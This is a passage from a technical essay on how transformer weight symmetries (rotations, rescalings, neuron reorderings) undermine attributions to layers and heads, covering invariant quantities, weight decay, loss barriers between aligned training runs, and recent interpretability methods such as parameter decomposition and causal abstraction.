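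### Quantities that no symmetry changes

The alternative is to report only what all equivalent networks share, such as the values in the last two columns of the table above, which are the same in every row.

François and Ravera recommend this approach over choosing preferred coordinates, though they offer a mathematical framework without experiments. For an attention head, they use the products W_O W_V and W_QᵀW_K, which don't depend on the head's internal coordinates. With rotary encoding, there is a separate invariant query–key product for each distance between tokens, because the score between two tokens is z_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K z_j, where R is the rotation for the distance between them.

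These products still change when the stream rotates. W_O W_V becomes Q W_O W_V Qᵀ, which has the same singular values but different entries. To get a number that survives this too, one can multiply the product by vectors that rotate with it. If u is the reading vector and z is a token's normalised stream, then

uᵀ W_O W_V z

is the margin, before the final scale, that the head would add by attending only to that token. François and Ravera also use the dot products between token states, which stay the same under rotation. By the same reasoning, the dot products among all the writes and the reading vector are invariant, and they include every block's direct share.

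Every invariant quantity discards some information:

| Quantity | Rewrites that leave it unchanged | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Products such as W_O W_V | Changes of coordinates inside a head | The meaning of single query, key or value coordinates |
| Dot products between writes and reading vectors | Rotations of the stream | The meaning of single stream coordinates |
| Centred writes, read as logit differences | Adding all-ones vectors in LayerNorm models, or one vector to every row of the unembedding | How much a block supports one token on its own |
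| Shares minus their averages | The above, and moving constants | The credit for constants |
| Effects of mean ablation | The above | The credit for constants, and the split between direct and indirect effects |

For the fourth row, let w̄_k be block k's average write over the reference prompts. The invariant share is

(u ⊙ γ) · (w_k − w̄_k) / ρ(x_K).

As with mean ablation, a constant moved into the block cancels. In the parallel-block example, the MLP's invariant share is −1, although two of the three canonical forms give it most of the credit. The invariant share measures only how much more the block supports the answer on this prompt than its average write would. The two shares sum to 1. The other 4 of the margin comes from constants and average behaviour, and the function gives no unique way to divide that part between the blocks.

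Shares of this kind and mean ablation both depend on the reference prompts, so a report has to name those prompts. This is better than depending on the choice of weights, because a researcher can state which prompts they used and others can vary them.

One can also repair gradient scores. *Same Function, Different Gradients* multiplies each matrix's norm by the norm of its gradient, which cancels any rescaling of a paired set of matrices. This fails when a transformation mixes a head's coordinates instead of just rescaling them. The paper therefore derives a second score for a product such as BA, equal to the length of the gradient with respect to the product, counting only changes that keep the product's rank. Any invertible change of coordinates between B and A leaves this score the same. It cannot score individual coordinates between the two matrices, since these have meaning only relative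 to an arbitrary basis.

All of these quantities change if a real computation moves between blocks, as they should. The output function alone reveals little about the intermediate layers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions that exclude degenerate cases, models with the same behaviour have final-layer representations related by an invertible linear map plus a constant. That result doesn't determine how earlier blocks divided the computation.

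### Does training settle the question?

One could object that these symmetries are irrelevant to any actual model, because training produced one set of weights and the other settings that compute the same function are hypothetical. On this view, if attention's output bias is (2, 1) in the trained model, then attention supplies (2, 1).

The objection holds for some claims. The actual weights matter to anyone who plans to round, prune or further train a network, because equivalent networks can respond differently to these changes. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) trained a small network on a one-dimensional regression task with a penalty that discourages some of the equivalent scale settings. Rescaling the weights changed the output by only about 10⁻¹⁷, but the penalty widened the range of learning rates at which training was stable.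 A weak penalty left the validation error about the same (0.5156, against 0.5169 without it), and a strong one raised it. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, a rescaling changed how AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, updated the product of two matrices, even when the researcher converted the optimiser's stored history to match.

The choice of coordinates also affects training speed at larger scale. The optimiser ARO takes each step in a rotated coordinate system. Gong and colleagues, who developed it, report that it trains models with up to 8 billion active parameters 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW. They suggest that much of the gain from recent optimisers comes from exploiting rotational symmetries. The speed-up does not prove this, since ARO differs from AdamW in other ways.

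Training can also favour some equivalent settings over others. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, favours balanced scales. Let A and B be two matrices that can be rescaled against each other, and let D = |A|² − |B|² be the difference between their sums of squared weights. Multiplying A by a factor and dividing B by it doesn't change the loss, so the loss gradients have equal effects on |A|² and |B|², and these cancel in D. For plain gradient descent with very small steps and weight decay of strength λ, this leaves

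dD/dt = −2λD.

With weight decay, D shrinks towards zero, which is the balanced form. Without it, D keeps its initial value, so the relative scale depends on the random starting weights. Training with Adam doesn't follow this equation exactly. The eight public models that *Same Function, Different Gradients* checked were close to balanced, which is consistent with weight decay but could also result from starting with matrices of similar size.

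Weight decay penalizes all neuron orderings and all rotations of the residual stream equally, because reordering neurons or rotating the stream doesn't change the sum of squared weights. Adam makes some rotations more likely than others, as the outlier coordinates in trained models suggest.

The parallel blocks show why this kind of preference doesn't settle how to assign credit. The two output biases affect the network only through their sum, so they always receive the same gradient. If both start at zero and the optimiser treats them alike, they stay equal throughout training. Training then picks out the row of the earlier table that puts half of the constant in each block. But it would do so whatever the blocks had learned, so the equal split reflects how training started, not what attention or the MLP contributes.

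People also do not always use the weights that training produced. Quantisation methods rescale and rotate them, and interpretability libraries fold them. A claim that holds only for the original weights may fail for the version people run or study.

### Aligning separately trained transformers

Comparing separate training runs is a more direct test. If training strongly preferred one member of each class of equivalent weights, two runs that learned similar functions should end up with similar weights. Theus and colleagues measured how far actual runs depart from this prediction.

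They moved in a straight line from the weights of one model to those of another and recorded the loss along the way. The "loss barrier" is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a weighted average of the losses at the two ends. They trained six-layer vision transformers with a stream width of 256 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, using four random seeds. They also trained two six-layer GPT-2-style models with a width of 512 on a collection of books.

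Before measuring the barrier, they aligned one model to the other with the reorderings and the single orthogonal matrix from the section on rotation. "Weight matching" finds these changes by comparing weights. "Learned matching" starts from that result and adjusts it to lower the loss of models roughly halfway between the two.

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
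| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream coordinates only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The large barriers in the first row show that weights from different runs don't match directly. Much of the mismatch disappears after exact rewrites, which change neither model's function. This weakens the objection from training, because much of the difference between runs' weights comes from an arbitrary choice among equivalent settings. The remaining barrier of 0.41 for the language models shows that alignment doesn't account for all of the mismatch.

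Theus and colleagues found that the orthogonal matrix from weight matching turned different directions by angles spread almost evenly around the circle, and they concluded that the rotation between two models is largely arbitrary. A random reordering of coordinates would also give a nearly even spread, so the spread doesn't show that anything more than a reordering is needed. The last two rows of the table are better evidence, because allowing rotations cut the language models' barrier from 1.58 to 0.41.

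The alignment in this experiment never moves anything between layers, so the method averages each layer in one model with the same layer in the other. This would probably fail if important computations were at different depths in the two models. The method's success is therefore indirect evidence that models with the same architecture and data divide the work between layers in compatible ways. However, Theus and colleagues didn't compare attributions, and the models are small.

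### How recent interpretability work handles the problem

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tries to split a model's trained weights into meaningful parts. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. On any one input, the model should need only a few pieces, and removing any combination of the others should leave its output largely unchanged. The method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, and trains the pieces to reduce that change. The researchers applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, then edited some pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

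The method can support claims about layers because each piece belongs to one matrix and so has a definite location. It gives less support for treating attention heads as units, since the pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads. Changes of coordinates shouldn't matter in principle. If a rewrite turns W into QW, multiplying each piece by Q gives a decomposition of the new matrix in which removing pieces has the same effect, though running the method again might not find it. If a rewrite moved a real computation to another block, the pieces would have to move too, since they must add up to the new weights.

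Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models solve a task in the same way, without requiring a description of how either does it. They create variants of each model by changing components that the task doesn't need. They check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. The score, called congruity, is 1 if this happens no more often than chance and 0 if it always happens.

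They tested the score on 600 small transformers that detect whether a list is a permutation, built from six hand-written algorithms. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two count its entries. The average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This is consistent with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

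The comparison allows linear maps between representations, so rotating the residual stream shouldn't affect it. But it applies to whole models, and the variants of each hand-written algorithm had different architectures. A high score doesn't imply that the same layers perform the same computation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) bears most directly on claims about layers. It examines causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher chooses an invertible "alignment map" that translates a layer's activations into new variables. The researcher then replaces some of these variables with their values from another input and translates the result back into activations. If the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts, this counts as evidence that the layer holds the algorithm's variables.

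They prove that, without restrictions on the map, this test can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that each layer can still lead to any output, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

In their experiments, a three-layer network checked whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal. Maps restricted to rotations and reflections matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third. Flexible non-linear maps matched it nearly perfectly in all three layers, so the match no longer suggested where the computation happened. Non-linear maps also gave a perfect match to a name-completion algorithm in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. That match failed when the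 test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, so testing on new material can expose some false matches.

A transformer's symmetries partly determine how flexible the map should be. The map has to allow rotations, because otherwise two rotated copies of one network could lead to different conclusions about the same layer. No general rewrite of a transformer's weights can apply an arbitrary non-linear map to the residual stream, so the symmetries give no reason to allow such maps. However, a network might still store some information in a non-linear form that only such a map could recover.
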